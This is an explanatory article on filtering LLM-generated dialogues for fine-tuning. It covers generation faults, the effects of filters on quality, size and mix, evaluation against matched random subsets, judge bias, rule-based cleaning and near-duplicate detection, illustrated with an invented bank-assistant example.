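# Filtering LLM-Generated Dialogues for Training: Methods, Effects and the Cost in Diversity

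## Generated dialogues and what a filter does to them

A generated dialogue is a conversation of two or more turns that a large language model (a program that continues text, like those behind ChatGPT) writes, wholly or in part, to train another model. The model that writes the dialogue is the generator, and the model trained on it is the student. Developers use generated dialogues to build chat assistants, customer-service agents and other conversational systems, and they usually discard some of the dialogues before training. The full set, before any are discarded, is the pool, and the rule for choosing which dialogues to keep is a filter.

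Researchers generate dialogues mainly to save money. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (Soudani, Petcu and colleagues, 2026) describes crowdsourcing, where paid workers write conversations to instructions, as expensive, hard to scale and poorly suited to specialised fields and languages with few resources. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates a cost of $1.30 for a conversation that humans wrote and labelled, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers, and about one cent for one that a small open model wrote and a second model labelled.

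Open multi-turn data is also scarce. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *TURNWISE* that open recipes for training assistants rely mainly on single-turn data, meaning one request and one answer. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on 10,000 extra generated conversations, then compared its replies to requests at the end of a conversation with its replies to the same requests asked alone. A judge model preferred the end-of-conversation replies 42.9% of the time, up from 30.1% before. In the same run, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.7 to 61.4.

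Developers usually train on dialogues by supervised fine-tuning. They start from a model that already writes fluent text, give it a conversation up to some point, *x*, and adjust its parameters θ to make the next reply in the data, *y*, more probable. Formally, they minimise the average of −log π(*y* | *x*), where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to that reply. This loss does not measure whether the reply is true or useful, so the model learns to imitate bad replies as well as good ones. Many developers compute the loss only on the assistant's turns, in which case bad user turns do harm indirectly, as context for the replies.

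### How developers generate dialogues

In the simplest method, one model writes both speakers. *Baize* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) took questions from Quora and Stack Overflow and had ChatGPT write a whole transcript around each in a single call. The team collected 111,500 dialogues this way for about $100. The replies were short, so for a later version the team called ChatGPT again for each assistant reply, which roughly quadrupled the average reply length in the Quora portion.

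*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes UltraChat, a set of about 1.5 million dialogues generated by two copies of ChatGPT taking turns, with one prompted to act as the user. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), prompting an assistant model to role-play the user was still the predominant way to simulate one.

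Given a minimal prompt, a language model tends to write the same conversation repeatedly, so developers vary the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues drew a random persona from a public collection for each opening message and prompted for one turn at a time, up to three turns. Others supply a scenario. For the SODA dataset, a language model expanded a single fact about social life into a short story and then wrote a conversation based on it.

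Some dialogues are only partly synthetic. WeakDAP, a 2022 method in the survey by Soudani and colleagues, keeps the opening of a real conversation and has a model write the rest. One variant replaces a different single turn in each new conversation, so a conversation with *n* turns yields *n* − 1 new ones. Graf and colleagues start with a real user's request and have a model write user turns to go before it, which paraphrase it or ask something related. Because the model writes each of those turns independently, the conversation is less likely to stray from the topic.

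### What goes wrong in the output

Generating more data stops helping fairly soon. Banerjee and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars spent, and they attributed the limit to the quality of the data. Their appendix and several other studies document the faults. The invented examples below illustrate these faults for a developer who wants conversations between customers and a bank's assistant.

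Some faults are mechanical. For example, the assistant explains how to freeze a card, and the text runs on into the customer's next question with no speaker tag in between. A student model trained on this learns to write the user's questions as well as its own answers. Banerjee and colleagues found missing tags and overruns like these, along with preambles ("Certainly! Here's a…") that they had expressly told the model not to write. Ding and colleagues reported a related problem they called role exchange, in which the model playing the user began answering like an assistant.

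Repeated templates are harder to spot because each copy looks fine alone. Thousands of customers might open with "I've been reviewing my finances lately and had a quick question." Assigning personas does not solve this. In the *Human or Synthetic?* data, the generator kept using a few stock openings whatever persona it had, and the rule against repetition removed many of the helpfulness conversations.

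Other faults show only when someone reads the whole conversation:

- Topic drift: a customer asks to dispute a charge, and by the fourth turn the assistant is recommending budgeting apps with the dispute still open.
- Contradiction: the assistant promises a new card in five working days and later says that it will arrive tomorrow.
- Unsupported claims: the assistant mentions a £84 payment at a petrol station, though neither the customer nor any account record has supplied one.
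- Ignored form: the customer wants numbered steps for freezing a card and gets a paragraph on why card security matters.

The way a dialogue is generated can cause faults. *ToolWeave* (2026), which covers dialogues where the assistant calls outside software, traces many unsupported values to generating the whole dialogue in one shot, because the model fills in arguments that neither the user nor an earlier call provided. In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, Li, Zhang and Ye (2026) had GPT-4o name the main fault in samples of 1,000 dialogues. Topic drift was the most common, at 5% to 11.5% depending on the sample, and a wrong form almost never came up. Selection methods had already picked these dialogues, so faults are probably more common in an unfiltered pool.

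The last fault can occur even in a well-written dialogue. A developer asks for a dialogue with the label "stolen card", and the generator produces a coherent exchange with a customer who wants a higher spending limit. A classifier trained on that dialogue would be learning from a wrong label. Soudani and colleagues describe two versions of the problem in Dialogic, a method from the GPT-3 period that generates each user message together with a structured record of what the user wants. The record may include something missing from the message (over-generation) or omit something the message contains (de-generation).

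### A filter and its three effects

Write the pool as *D* = {d₁, …, d_N}. A filter has a score *s*(*d*), which assigns a number to each dialogue, and a threshold *t*. The kept set is

Dₜ = {d ∈ D : s(d) ≥ t},

and the keep rate is *k* = |Dₜ| / |D|, the share of the pool that survives. A yes-or-no rule such as "every turn has a speaker tag" fits the same definition, with a score of 1 or 0 and a threshold of 1. Where developers apply several filters in a row, the keep rates multiply, provided that each one refers to what the previous step left.

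Banerjee and colleagues generated 214,528 candidate conversations for their helpfulness task and kept 105,882 (49%) after filtering. Generating all the candidates cost $15.56, so they spent about $8 on conversations they discarded. Labelling the remaining conversations, with 32 votes from a larger model on each, cost $1,052.67. At those prices, a developer can afford to discard many candidates if the filter itself is cheap.

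A filter changes three things. The first is average quality, as measured by the score *s*. The mean of *s* over the kept set cannot be lower than the mean over the pool, even if *s* measures nothing of value, so a higher average on the filter's own score is not evidence that the filter works.

Filtering also reduces the number of examples, which can help or hurt the student. Fewer examples carry less information, but with a fixed number of passes through the data they also mean fewer training steps, which sometimes helps. In *Human or Synthetic?* one student, Olmo 3 7B, won 87.6% of comparisons against reference replies at its best, but 79.4% when trained on roughly 98,000 generated examples, which cost $1,000. A filter could have raised the score merely by shrinking that larger set.

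Filtering also changes the mix of dialogues unless every kind passes at the same rate. If kind *i* makes up a share pᵢ of the pool and passes at rate kᵢ, its share of the kept set is pᵢkᵢ / k, where k is the overall pass rate. In the bank example, the pool has 8,000 routine questions and 2,000 complaints. If the score favours conversations that end tidily, 60% of the questions might pass but only 20% of the complaints, leaving 4,800 questions and 400 complaints. This unintentionally cuts complaints from 20% of the data to under 8%.

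Such shifts can also distort comparisons of the data itself. *CIRCLED* (2026), a set of generated dialogues for image search, scored lower on naturalness than its unfiltered version. The unfiltered dialogues were longer, and the judge model gave longer sessions higher marks. Naturalness scores did not differ significantly among sessions with the same number of turns.

A theorem from Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, has the same three parts. Their setting is reinforcement learning from recorded conversations, where the student should finish a task in as few turns as possible. Each training conversation *i* has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected number of turns on real tasks is at most

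Σ wᵢTᵢ + C·H·√[(KL + log(2/δ)) / n] + Δ.

Here Tᵢ is the expected number of turns on training task *i*, *H* is the maximum allowed, *C* is a constant, and KL measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model from its starting point. The effective sample size *n* equals 1/Σwᵢ², and Δ is the largest gap that can result from differences between the weighted training tasks and the real ones.

A filter is the special case in which each of the *m* kept dialogues has weight 1/*m* and every other dialogue has weight zero, so *n* = *m*. Good filtering shrinks the first term. Keeping half the pool multiplies the second term by √2 if nothing else changes. A lopsided filter enlarges Δ. The result is an upper bound for weights fixed in advance, so it shows that the three effects can trade off, but not which one dominates in a given case.

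So when a student improves after filtering, any of the three may be responsible. Training a second student on a matched random subset, a random sample of the pool as large as the filtered set, at least removes the difference in size. Filtering also cannot add dialogues, so if the generator never wrote a complaint about a frozen account, no threshold will produce one. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes generation as determining which interactions exist in the data, and filtering as determining which of them stay.

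### Selection, repair and weighting

Developers often say "filtering" when they mean selection, which picks a fixed number of dialogues and takes into account what it has already picked. If two nearly identical dialogues both score high, a threshold filter keeps both, whereas a selection method can keep one and skip the other. The two methods are easy to combine. Li and colleagues apply a threshold first and then select 10,000 dialogues from those that pass.

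Repair fixes a flawed dialogue so that it can be kept. Banerjee and colleagues inserted missing speaker tags, cut off overruns and stripped preambles before they discarded anything. *SALMONN-duo* (2026), a project on voice assistants that listen while they talk, combines repair and removal in one pipeline. If the user's latest turn is a question and the assistant's reply is judged wrong, a model writes a new reply. The pipeline discards empty or code-like text. Repair protects the size and mix of the dataset, but a rewritten reply is also generated text and may have new faults.

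Down-weighting keeps every dialogue but gives some less weight in the loss. Verma and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no filter throws away useful signal, and they train a small add-on network to set each conversation's weight according to how well the student model then does on held-out real tasks. This method needs real validation data, which developers who generate dialogues because they lack real ones may not have.

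### The kinds of filter

In their survey, Soudani and colleagues sort filters into two broad groups. Noise and lexical filters remove conversations that are unfinished, repetitive, toxic or the wrong length. Consistency filters check the turns against each other, a persona or a source document. For dialogues built on documents, this is a factual check. For booking and similar tasks, they treat names and values drawn directly from a database as correct, so those need no such check.

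Current filtering methods go beyond the two groups. Fixed rules for malformed and repeated text take the least compute. Filters that score general quality use judge models, which grade a dialogue against written criteria, or reward models, which learn from preference data to score a response. Narrower checks test whether a dialogue matches its label, persona or source. Some methods score whole conversations instead of single turns, and others use signals from the student model, such as the probability it already assigns to a reply.

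## How to test whether a filter helped

A developer can test any filter by training one student model on the filtered dialogues and another on a matched random subset, then comparing the two on real conversations. Published comparisons often skip part of this procedure, and the omission can change the result.

### The procedure

Before generating anything, the developer sets aside some real conversations as a test set. The developer should not use these in the generator's prompts or to pick the filter's threshold. It is safer to choose the threshold on a separate batch of real conversations, because someone who tries ten thresholds and reports the best test score has partly fitted the filter to the test. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how much repeated tries can raise the best score. One control picked recipes for building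 a training set at random, and its best score still climbed to 41.17 by the eleventh step, while the individual results varied widely.

The developer then trains several copies of the same base model with the same settings, each on a different dataset. The developer scores these copies and the original base model on the test set.

| Compare | With | The difference reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | Base model | Whether the generated dialogues teach the student anything |
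| Matched random subset | Full pool | The smaller size alone |
| Filtered set | Matched random subset | Which dialogues the filter chose, in both quality and mix |
| Filtered set | Random subset with the same mix | Which dialogues the filter chose within each kind |
| Filtered set | Full pool | Size, quality and mix together |

Write U(S) for the test score after training on a set S. With D for the full pool, F for the filtered set and R for the matched random subset,

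U(F) − U(D) = [U(F) − U(R)] + [U(R) − U(D)].

The filter's effect is only U(F) − U(R), the gain from training on the filtered dialogues rather than on a random subset of the same size. The developer could get the rest of the change by deleting dialogues at random, which requires no filter.

To draw a random subset with the same mix, the developer needs labels for the kinds of dialogue. In the bank example, the filter kept 4,800 routine questions and 400 complaints, so the developer draws 4,800 routine questions and 400 complaints at random. Any remaining gap comes from which questions and complaints the filter kept.

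Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) report in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* that researchers often leave the base model out of their comparisons. In some of the paper's own settings, even the strongest selection methods did no better than the base model.

Tests on real conversations also need reference scores for guessing and for training on real data. *Beyond Mode Collapse* reports both, though it compares ways of generating dialogues and not filters. The project trained classifiers on generated maths-tutoring conversations and tested them on real ones, a design called "train on synthetic, test on real". One classifier predicted whether the session had cleared up the student's confusion. Always guessing the more common answer scored 0.37 on macro F1 (an average of performance on each possible answer, where 1 is perfect), and a classifier trained on real conversations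 scored 0.79. Training on conversations that GPT-5.6 Terra wrote unaided gave 0.50. When a separate model first planned the sequence of tutor and student moves, the score rose to 0.65, about two-thirds of the way from guessing to real data. For another label, whether the conversation had drifted off topic, almost every synthetic set scored 0.48, the same as guessing. That test could not rank the datasets, which would have been hard to see without the score for guessing.

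### How many runs it takes

Two training runs on the same data give different students, because the random seed changes the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured this effect in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* while fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured until then.

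They also worked out how many runs per dataset it would take to detect a real difference of size g:

n ≳ 2 · [(1.96 + 1.28) · σ / g]².

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, and the two constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With σ = 4.4 points, detecting a gap of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per dataset, and detecting a gap of 3.2 points takes about 40. These figures are rough because three runs narrow σ only to between 2.3 and 27.7 points. The models were also mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word and may vary more between runs than other models. A developer with a different student model should measure σ by training on one dataset a few times before drawing conclusions from a gap.

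The random subset needs to be redrawn for every run, because scores also depend on which examples are drawn. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, drew five random sets of 10,000 examples from the same pool. Average scores ranged from 57.0 to 59.3 with one student model and from 51.6 to 54.0 with another. If compared with a single draw, a useless filter could appear to help or hurt by a couple of points.

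### Tokens and response length

Two sets with the same number of dialogues can contain very different amounts of text. Suppose the bank's filter tends to keep thorough answers, and the 5,200 dialogues it keeps average 900 tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes), against 600 for the pool. The filtered set then has about 4.7 million tokens, while a random subset of 5,200 dialogues has about 3.1 million. A random subset would need 7,800 dialogues to match the filtered set's token count. Since no random subset can match both counts, the developer should train one student on a subset of each size. If the student trained on the filtered set beats both, the amount of data does not explain the improvement.

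Scores used in practice strongly favour short or long examples. In experiments by Xia and colleagues, a measure of how hard an instruction is for the model to follow selected instructions averaging only 42 tokens. Ranking by cross-entropy, the training loss on the text, favoured examples with long responses.

Selecting for length alone can also help. Xia and colleagues grouped examples by topic and picked from each group by length. With Llama 3 8B as the student, this scored 56.2 on one pool and 55.5 on the other, while the best random draws scored 54.0 and 54.4. With Qwen2 7B it did no better than random. When a quality score favours long replies, its gains may therefore come from length. A filter that keeps the longest dialogues takes almost no compute and makes a good extra baseline.

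### When one judge both filters and grades

Many developers filter with a judge model and then use the same judge to compare the student models. Suppose the judge's score for a dialogue is s = q + b, where q is real quality and b is the judge's bias, such as a bias toward long or polite replies. Filtering on s raises both parts, and the student learns to imitate both. When the same judge grades the student, b counts as improvement, so the student can score higher even if q has not changed.

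Evaluating with a different LLM judge from the one used for filtering helps only to the extent that their biases differ. It is better to add a measure that doesn't rely on an LLM judge, such as whether the customer's card ended up frozen, or ratings from people who don't know which student model wrote the reply.

Results graded by a judge model can differ sharply from results on other tests, even when no judge did the filtering. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 326,000 examples by the same instruction-difficulty measure in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model grades open-ended replies, the student scored 57.4, against 43.2 for a random set drawn evenly from the pool's sources. Anyone relying on that test alone would have chosen the filter, but the student's average over all seven tests was 35.7, against 47.5 for the random set.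 On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, it scored 17.0 against 87.9.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, filtered data with a judge model but graded the trained students on benchmarks with checkable answers. They kept the student model and training settings fixed and compared two large open datasets, Tulu (95% single-turn) and SmolTalk (70% multi-turn). Llama 3.3 70B rated each user request from "very poor" to "excellent". It also scored multi-turn responses from 0 to 5, while a reward model scored single-turn ones.

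The team took samples of about 100,000 examples each from Tulu and SmolTalk and kept only excellent requests with top-scoring responses, about 80,000 in all. Llama 3.1 8B trained on this mixture averaged 48.3 over 14 benchmarks, against 48.1 when trained on the unfiltered Tulu sample and 48.9 on the unfiltered SmolTalk sample. On HumanEval, a coding test, it scored 48.8, below its scores with the unfiltered samples (50.6 and 52.4). Filtering had also reduced requests for information to 12% of the data, from 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk. Adding back about 3,000 examples from the depleted categories, under looser thresholds, raised the HumanEval score to 51.2 and the average to 48.6.

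At full scale the recipe produced 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tulu and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. Its average benchmark score was 51.6, compared with 50.3 for Tulu and 51.4 for SmolTalk, and the 0.2-point lead over SmolTalk is too small to mean much. The results table also lists identical scores for two benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, in every column, which looks like a copying error. Because the filtered set mixes two sources, a random sample of the combined pool would be a fairer baseline. The response score barely filtered the multi-turn examples, since nearly 90% of them received the top mark of 5.

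### Four simple measures under an equal token budget

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, asked which simple measures of an example predict how much a student learns from it. They tested four:

- Length: the number of tokens in the whole example.
- Response ratio: the number of response tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens.
- Semantic density: how rare the response's tokens are, on average, in the dataset.
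- Alignment: how similar the prompt and response are in meaning, as the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each text).

For each measure, they sorted the examples by score, cut the list into three bins with about a third of the tokens each, and trained a separate student on each bin. Two base models (Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), two datasets, four measures and three bins made 48 runs. During training they checked perplexity, which is lower when the model gives more probability to held-out answers. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 grade replies to 100 held-out prompts from 1 to 10. None of the four measures uses a judge, so this grading is not circular.

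Response ratio was the most robust predictor. Its top bin had a clear advantage in perplexity and was towards the higher end of the judge's scores in all four combinations of model and dataset. The judge's scores were much less decisive, and their confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

Alignment looked useful on the Natural Instructions dataset, but on FLAN the middle alignment bin did best. This may be because the high-ratio examples were concentrated in different bins. On Natural Instructions, 48.7% of them were in the top alignment bin. On FLAN, 49.2% were in the middle bin and only 20.0% in the top.

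To check this explanation, the team did 24 more training runs, which they call a cross-ablation. They removed the examples with the highest response ratios and sorted the rest into new alignment bins, then did the reverse. With Qwen on FLAN, the middle alignment bin lost its advantage once the high-ratio examples were removed. Removing the high-alignment examples barely changed the results for response ratio. So part of alignment's apparent value came from its overlap with response ratio, though the overlap did not explain the results for semantic density.

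The likely reason for the result is that the bins had equal total tokens but very unequal numbers of answer tokens, and the student learns mainly from the answers. In FLAN's top response-ratio bin, the median prompt had 44 tokens and the median answer 24.5. In the other two bins, the median prompt had 113.5 tokens and the median answer 3, because many answers were single words such as "positive". For dialogues, this suggests matching the number of assistant tokens as well as the total.

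The experiment ran each configuration with one seed, on a 10% sample of each training set, and the results describe early training. Natural Instructions and FLAN contain tasks with single answers, not dialogues. In a conversation, the prompt for each reply includes everything before it, so the ratio tends to fall with every turn, and filtering on it could favour short exchanges with long-winded replies. Necula and colleagues advise against using any single measure as a universal filter, partly because selecting for a high ratio penalises short answers that are correct.

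### How hard random selection is to beat

In 2024 two groups reported that random selection was surprisingly hard to beat. Xia and colleagues tested six methods that don't rely on a stronger outside model. Each picked 10,000 examples from one of two very large pools: OpenHermes 2.5, which is mostly generated text, and WildChat, which records real conversations with ChatGPT. None consistently beat random selection by more than a point, and some did worse than the worst random draw. In the team's significance tests, no method was reliably better, but the tests compared scores across benchmarks of very different difficulty, so they would probably have missed modest gains. Diddee and Ippolito (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Chasing Random* with other datasets and budgets, and added that selecting the data can cost more than training on all of it.

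Later work has qualified this finding. Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples for several tasks at once from pools of up to 5.8 million, and most methods did worse than random selection. The best method, RDS+, runs a few dozen to a few hundred examples of the target task through the model and picks pool examples with similar internal representations. It averaged 50.9, against 47.5 for the evenly drawn random set and 44.5 for a plain random sample, so the choice of random baseline changed the measured gain by three points. When the reference examples came from WildChat instead of the target tasks, RDS+ dropped to 47.8, about the same as the evenly drawn random set.

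Nayak and colleagues followed up with three seeds per method and three random draws at each size. Targeted selection usually won at 500 or 1,000 examples, but random often caught up as the sets grew towards 10,000. Changing the pool changed which method came out ahead. They also proved an upper limit on how much worse a random sample of B examples can do than the subset closest to the target task:

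extra loss ≤ C · [c·r·B^(−1/d) + r·√(log(1/δ) / 2B) + W(pool, target) + W(best subset, target)].

The limit holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. r measures how spread out the pool is, d is the number of dimensions in the representation, C and c are constants, and W is the distance between two sets of examples. The terms with B shrink as the sample grows, but the distance between the pool and the target does not. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which language models do not have, so it is at most a guide. It suggests that selection can help more when the pool is far from the task. Dialogues that a developer generated for one task should start closer to it, which would make random selection harder to beat.

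The most recent explanation is that random selection better preserves the variety of the full dataset. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) compared random selection with five ways of choosing the hardest examples, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random selection was consistently competitive and often best. They then grouped the examples by similarity and measured how much each subset's mix of groups differed from the full set's. Random subsets always differed least, and larger differences went with lower accuracy (rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90). Taking one example from each group did about as well as random selection on these narrow datasets. On Tülu 3, a mixture of many domains, it beat random selection at small subset sizes.

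Some new methods are reported to beat random selection. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports gains of 1% to 3% over the best competing method when choosing 10,000 examples, with larger gains over the full pool when the pool was noisy. The 1% to 3% margin is smaller than the roughly 4% spread between random draws in the 2024 experiments. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) reports consistently beating random selection on code, even when keeping 75% of the pool. Selection took about an hour on four GPUs, while random sampling takes almost no time. Nearly all of this evidence comes from instruction data with few multi-turn conversations, so for dialogue filters it mainly provides a baseline to beat.

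### A misleading comparison

Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored 62,562 examples, nearly all with generated reasoning, for how well the text showed the reasoning happening, and kept the best 15,607. A student model trained on these scored 69.5, the same as one trained on all the examples, so the filter seemed to have found the quarter of the data that mattered. But a student trained on 15,607 random examples scored 69.0, only 0.5 points lower, though they had predicted a gap of more than two points.

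In the bank's version, which uses invented numbers, the filtered set scores higher, so it is even more tempting to conclude that the filter helped. The developer filters 10,000 generated dialogues down to 5,200 and trains three student models on each set. The score is the share of 500 real customer conversations in which human reviewers say the student would have solved the problem.

| Training set | Three runs | Average | Routine questions | Complaints |
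|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool (10,000) | 61, 64, 61 | 62 | 63 | 58 |
| Filtered (5,200) | 66, 65, 67 | 66 | 70 | 50 |
| Matched random (5,200) | 67, 64, 67 | 66 | 68 | 58 |

The bottom row shows that the whole gain comes from using fewer dialogues. Without that row, the developer would report that filtering added four points. A plausible cause is that the number of passes was fixed, so the full pool gave the student about twice as many training steps on the generator's stock phrases. Training on the full pool for half as many steps would test this without any filter.

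The two smaller sets led to equal average scores, but the filtered set has 400 complaints and the random subset has about 1,040. The filtered student scores two points higher on routine questions and eight points lower on complaints. These differences cancel out in the average because complaints make up a fifth of the test. But the test set has only 100 complaints, so eight points is eight conversations, and the developer should collect more real complaints before blaming the filter.

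## Removing malformed and repeated dialogues with rules

Fixed rules and small classifiers are the cheapest filters, and developers usually run them first, which saves money on later steps. Banerjee and colleagues would have paid about $1,080 more if they had labelled all 214,528 candidates instead of only those that passed their rules.

The order also changes which dialogues survive. Suppose one in ten generated dialogues starts with a preamble such as "Certainly! Here's a conversation". If the developer strips preambles first, those dialogues can still pass the later filters. If a filter for repeated text runs first, it may discard a tenth of the pool because of a sentence that a simple rule could have removed.

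### Format, speakers and preambles

A format check looks for faults that a program can recognise without understanding the text, such as missing speaker tags or speakers who don't alternate. *BanglaShop-CRS* (2026), which describes generated shopping conversations in Bangla, lists cut-off dialogues, unreadable characters and unfilled template slots as other faults of this kind. In the bank example, an unfilled slot would leave the customer saying "My name is {customer_name}".

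Some faults are specific to one generator. *CAT-Translate* (2026) describes a rule that removes any output containing the special characters that gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, uses to mark its reasoning. Another rule removes translations with more than twice as many formatting symbols as the original text. Both rules apply to translations, but a dialogue generator can leak the same reasoning markers.

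Speaker names need standardising before these rules can work, because some datasets call the speakers "human" and "gpt" and others call them "user" and "assistant". *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that automatically converts such variants to one pair of names.

If only a late turn is faulty, the developer can keep the earlier turns. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes checking the response at each turn separately and keeping the conversation up to the first response when the second fails. This keeps more data but shortens some dialogues. If complaints run longer than routine questions and the generator tends to fail late, many complaint dialogues will end before the bank resolves the problem.

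Another option is to retry during generation. Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers*, generated conversations in 29 languages and removed incomplete or repetitive utterances. They allowed two retries, each with two more candidate outputs than the previous attempt, and dropped any conversation that had fewer than four turns at the end.

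### Length, language and safety

Length limits remove fragments and runaway text, but setting the minimum too high can hurt the trained model. *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) compared several minimum lengths for general fine-tuning data. Dropping everything under 1,024 tokens shrank the dataset a lot and lowered the student's scores, particularly in reasoning and maths, so the project dropped only sequences under 24 tokens.

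Banerjee and colleagues filtered their generated conversations to match a histogram of token lengths from human conversations that Anthropic had collected. This cut the average length from 227 to 180 tokens, the same as the human average. Their test prompts came from the same human collection, so the length filter also made the training data more like the test data.

Language detection matters most when the generator is meant to write in a language other than English, because it may slip back into English. Njifenjou and colleagues took the detector's two best guesses for each text and dropped the text if the guesses left out the target language or included English. Mixed-language text is harder for a simple detector to identify. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes using specialised models to remove unnatural language mixing. A bank whose customers switch between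 languages would want to keep some mixed-language dialogues.

Safety filters usually use a small classifier to score text for toxicity. The *CuratorKIT* library immediately accepts text with a low score and rejects text with a high score. It sends only the text in between to a language model, so the check that takes more compute runs on few items. Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply this filter to source text before generating anything from it. They also reject text containing passwords or access keys instead of blanking them out, because the surrounding words would still teach a student model what leaked credentials look like. They replace personal names with realistic substitutes, since placeholders would damage the text.

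A toxicity score measures the words in a dialogue, so it can penalize a good dialogue that needs harsh language. A dialogue in which an angry customer swears about a frozen account might fail the check even if the assistant handles the complaint well. To allow for this, *CuratorKIT* recommends a higher pass threshold for clinical, legal and social science text.

### A worked example from 2022

*SODA* (Kim, Hessel and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail what each filtering step removed from an initial set of 2.2 million everyday conversations written by GPT-3.5.

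| Step | What they removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Repetition, missing speaker names | 6.3% |
| Turn limits | Fewer than 4 turns or more than 20 | 5.7% |
| Number of speakers | More than two speakers | 11.3% |
| Type of speaker | A speaker who is not human, such as a dog or a broomstick | 5.6% |
| Safety model | Situations that call for intervention, such as crimes and emergencies | 4.3% |
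| Toxicity service | Scores above 0.5 for violence, hate or sexual content | About 1% |
| Check against the source | The event behind the conversation is missing | About 5% |

After all the steps, 1,486,896 conversations remained, or 68.9%. The listed shares give a lower figure. Multiplying the shares kept at each step gives about 67%, and subtracting all the removed shares from 100% gives about 61%.

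The largest cut removed conversations among three or more people, which may have been good, because SODA was meant to contain only two-speaker dialogues. The safety step also removed emergencies, so a student model trained on SODA has few examples of how to respond to someone in that situation.

Kim and colleagues kept down the cost of checking for human speakers by using rules first. They looked for each speaker's name in a list of names, then for words such as "mom" or "Mr.", and asked GPT-3.5 only about the speakers who matched neither. The last step in the table used GPT-3.5 instead of rules to judge every conversation.

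Human raters preferred SODA to two datasets of human-written conversations on almost every criterion. They rated only the filtered data, so their preference reflects the generation method and the filters together.

### Measuring whether two dialogues are the same

Developers can easily find exact duplicates by computing a hash of each dialogue, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical text, and keeping one dialogue per hash. This misses copies that differ by even one word. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared methods on 13,197 prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT. Exact matching flagged 5.81% as duplicates, and a near-duplicate method flagged 31.32%.

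Near-duplicate filters need a measure of similarity and a threshold. Three measures are common:

- N-gram overlap compares the sets of *n*-word sequences in two texts. The Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the score is 2*L* / (*m* + *n*).
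- Embedding similarity is the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings. Texts with similar meanings should score close to 1 even if they share few words.

The customer messages "I need to freeze my card because I lost it" and "I need to freeze my card because someone stole it" each have ten words, and so eight three-word sequences. They share five of these sequences, from "I need to" through "my card because", and 8 + 8 − 5 = 11 appear in at least one message, so the Jaccard similarity is 5/11, or 0.45. For ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence is "I need to freeze my card because … it", which has eight words, so the score is (2 × 8)/(10 + 10), or 0.80.

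The second, "Please block my debit card, it's gone missing", shares no three-word sequence with the original, so the Jaccard similarity is 0. The longest common subsequence is "my … card", which gives a ROUGE-L of 4/18 = 0.22.

For a bank that treats lost and stolen cards as separate problems, both word-based measures wrongly score the stolen-card message as a near-copy and the paraphrase as unrelated. An embedding should match the paraphrase much better, but it would probably also place the lost-card and stolen-card messages close together.

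Comparing every pair is slow. A pool of 214,528 dialogues has about 23 billion pairs. A method called MinHash avoids most of the work by applying many random hash functions to each dialogue's n-grams and storing only the smallest value from each function. The chance that two dialogues have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matching values estimates it. The developer then splits the values into *b* bands of *r* values each, and compares two dialogues only if they agree on a whole band. A pair with Jaccard similarity *J* reaches that comparison with probability

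1 − (1 − *J*ʳ)ᵇ.

With eight bands of eight values, the probability that two dialogues match in at least one band is about 99% if their similarity is 0.9 and about 3% if it is 0.5.

Many pipelines use MinHash and then a second pass with embeddings. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which deals with factual claims rather than dialogues, explains that the second pass was needed because MinHash caught near-copies but missed paraphrases. *Fine-T2I* (2026) skips MinHash for its generated image prompts because many share a template but differ in important details. Embedding filters can remove many examples even after other cleaning. In *Prosa* (2026), a test built from real Portuguese conversations, removing pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more cut the set from 2,537 to 2,097.

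These projects set their cosine thresholds from 0.70 to 0.92, but the values are not directly comparable because different embedding models give different scores to the same pair. *CAT-Translate* reports tuning its duplicate filter by hand because the project lacked the resources to train models with and without it.

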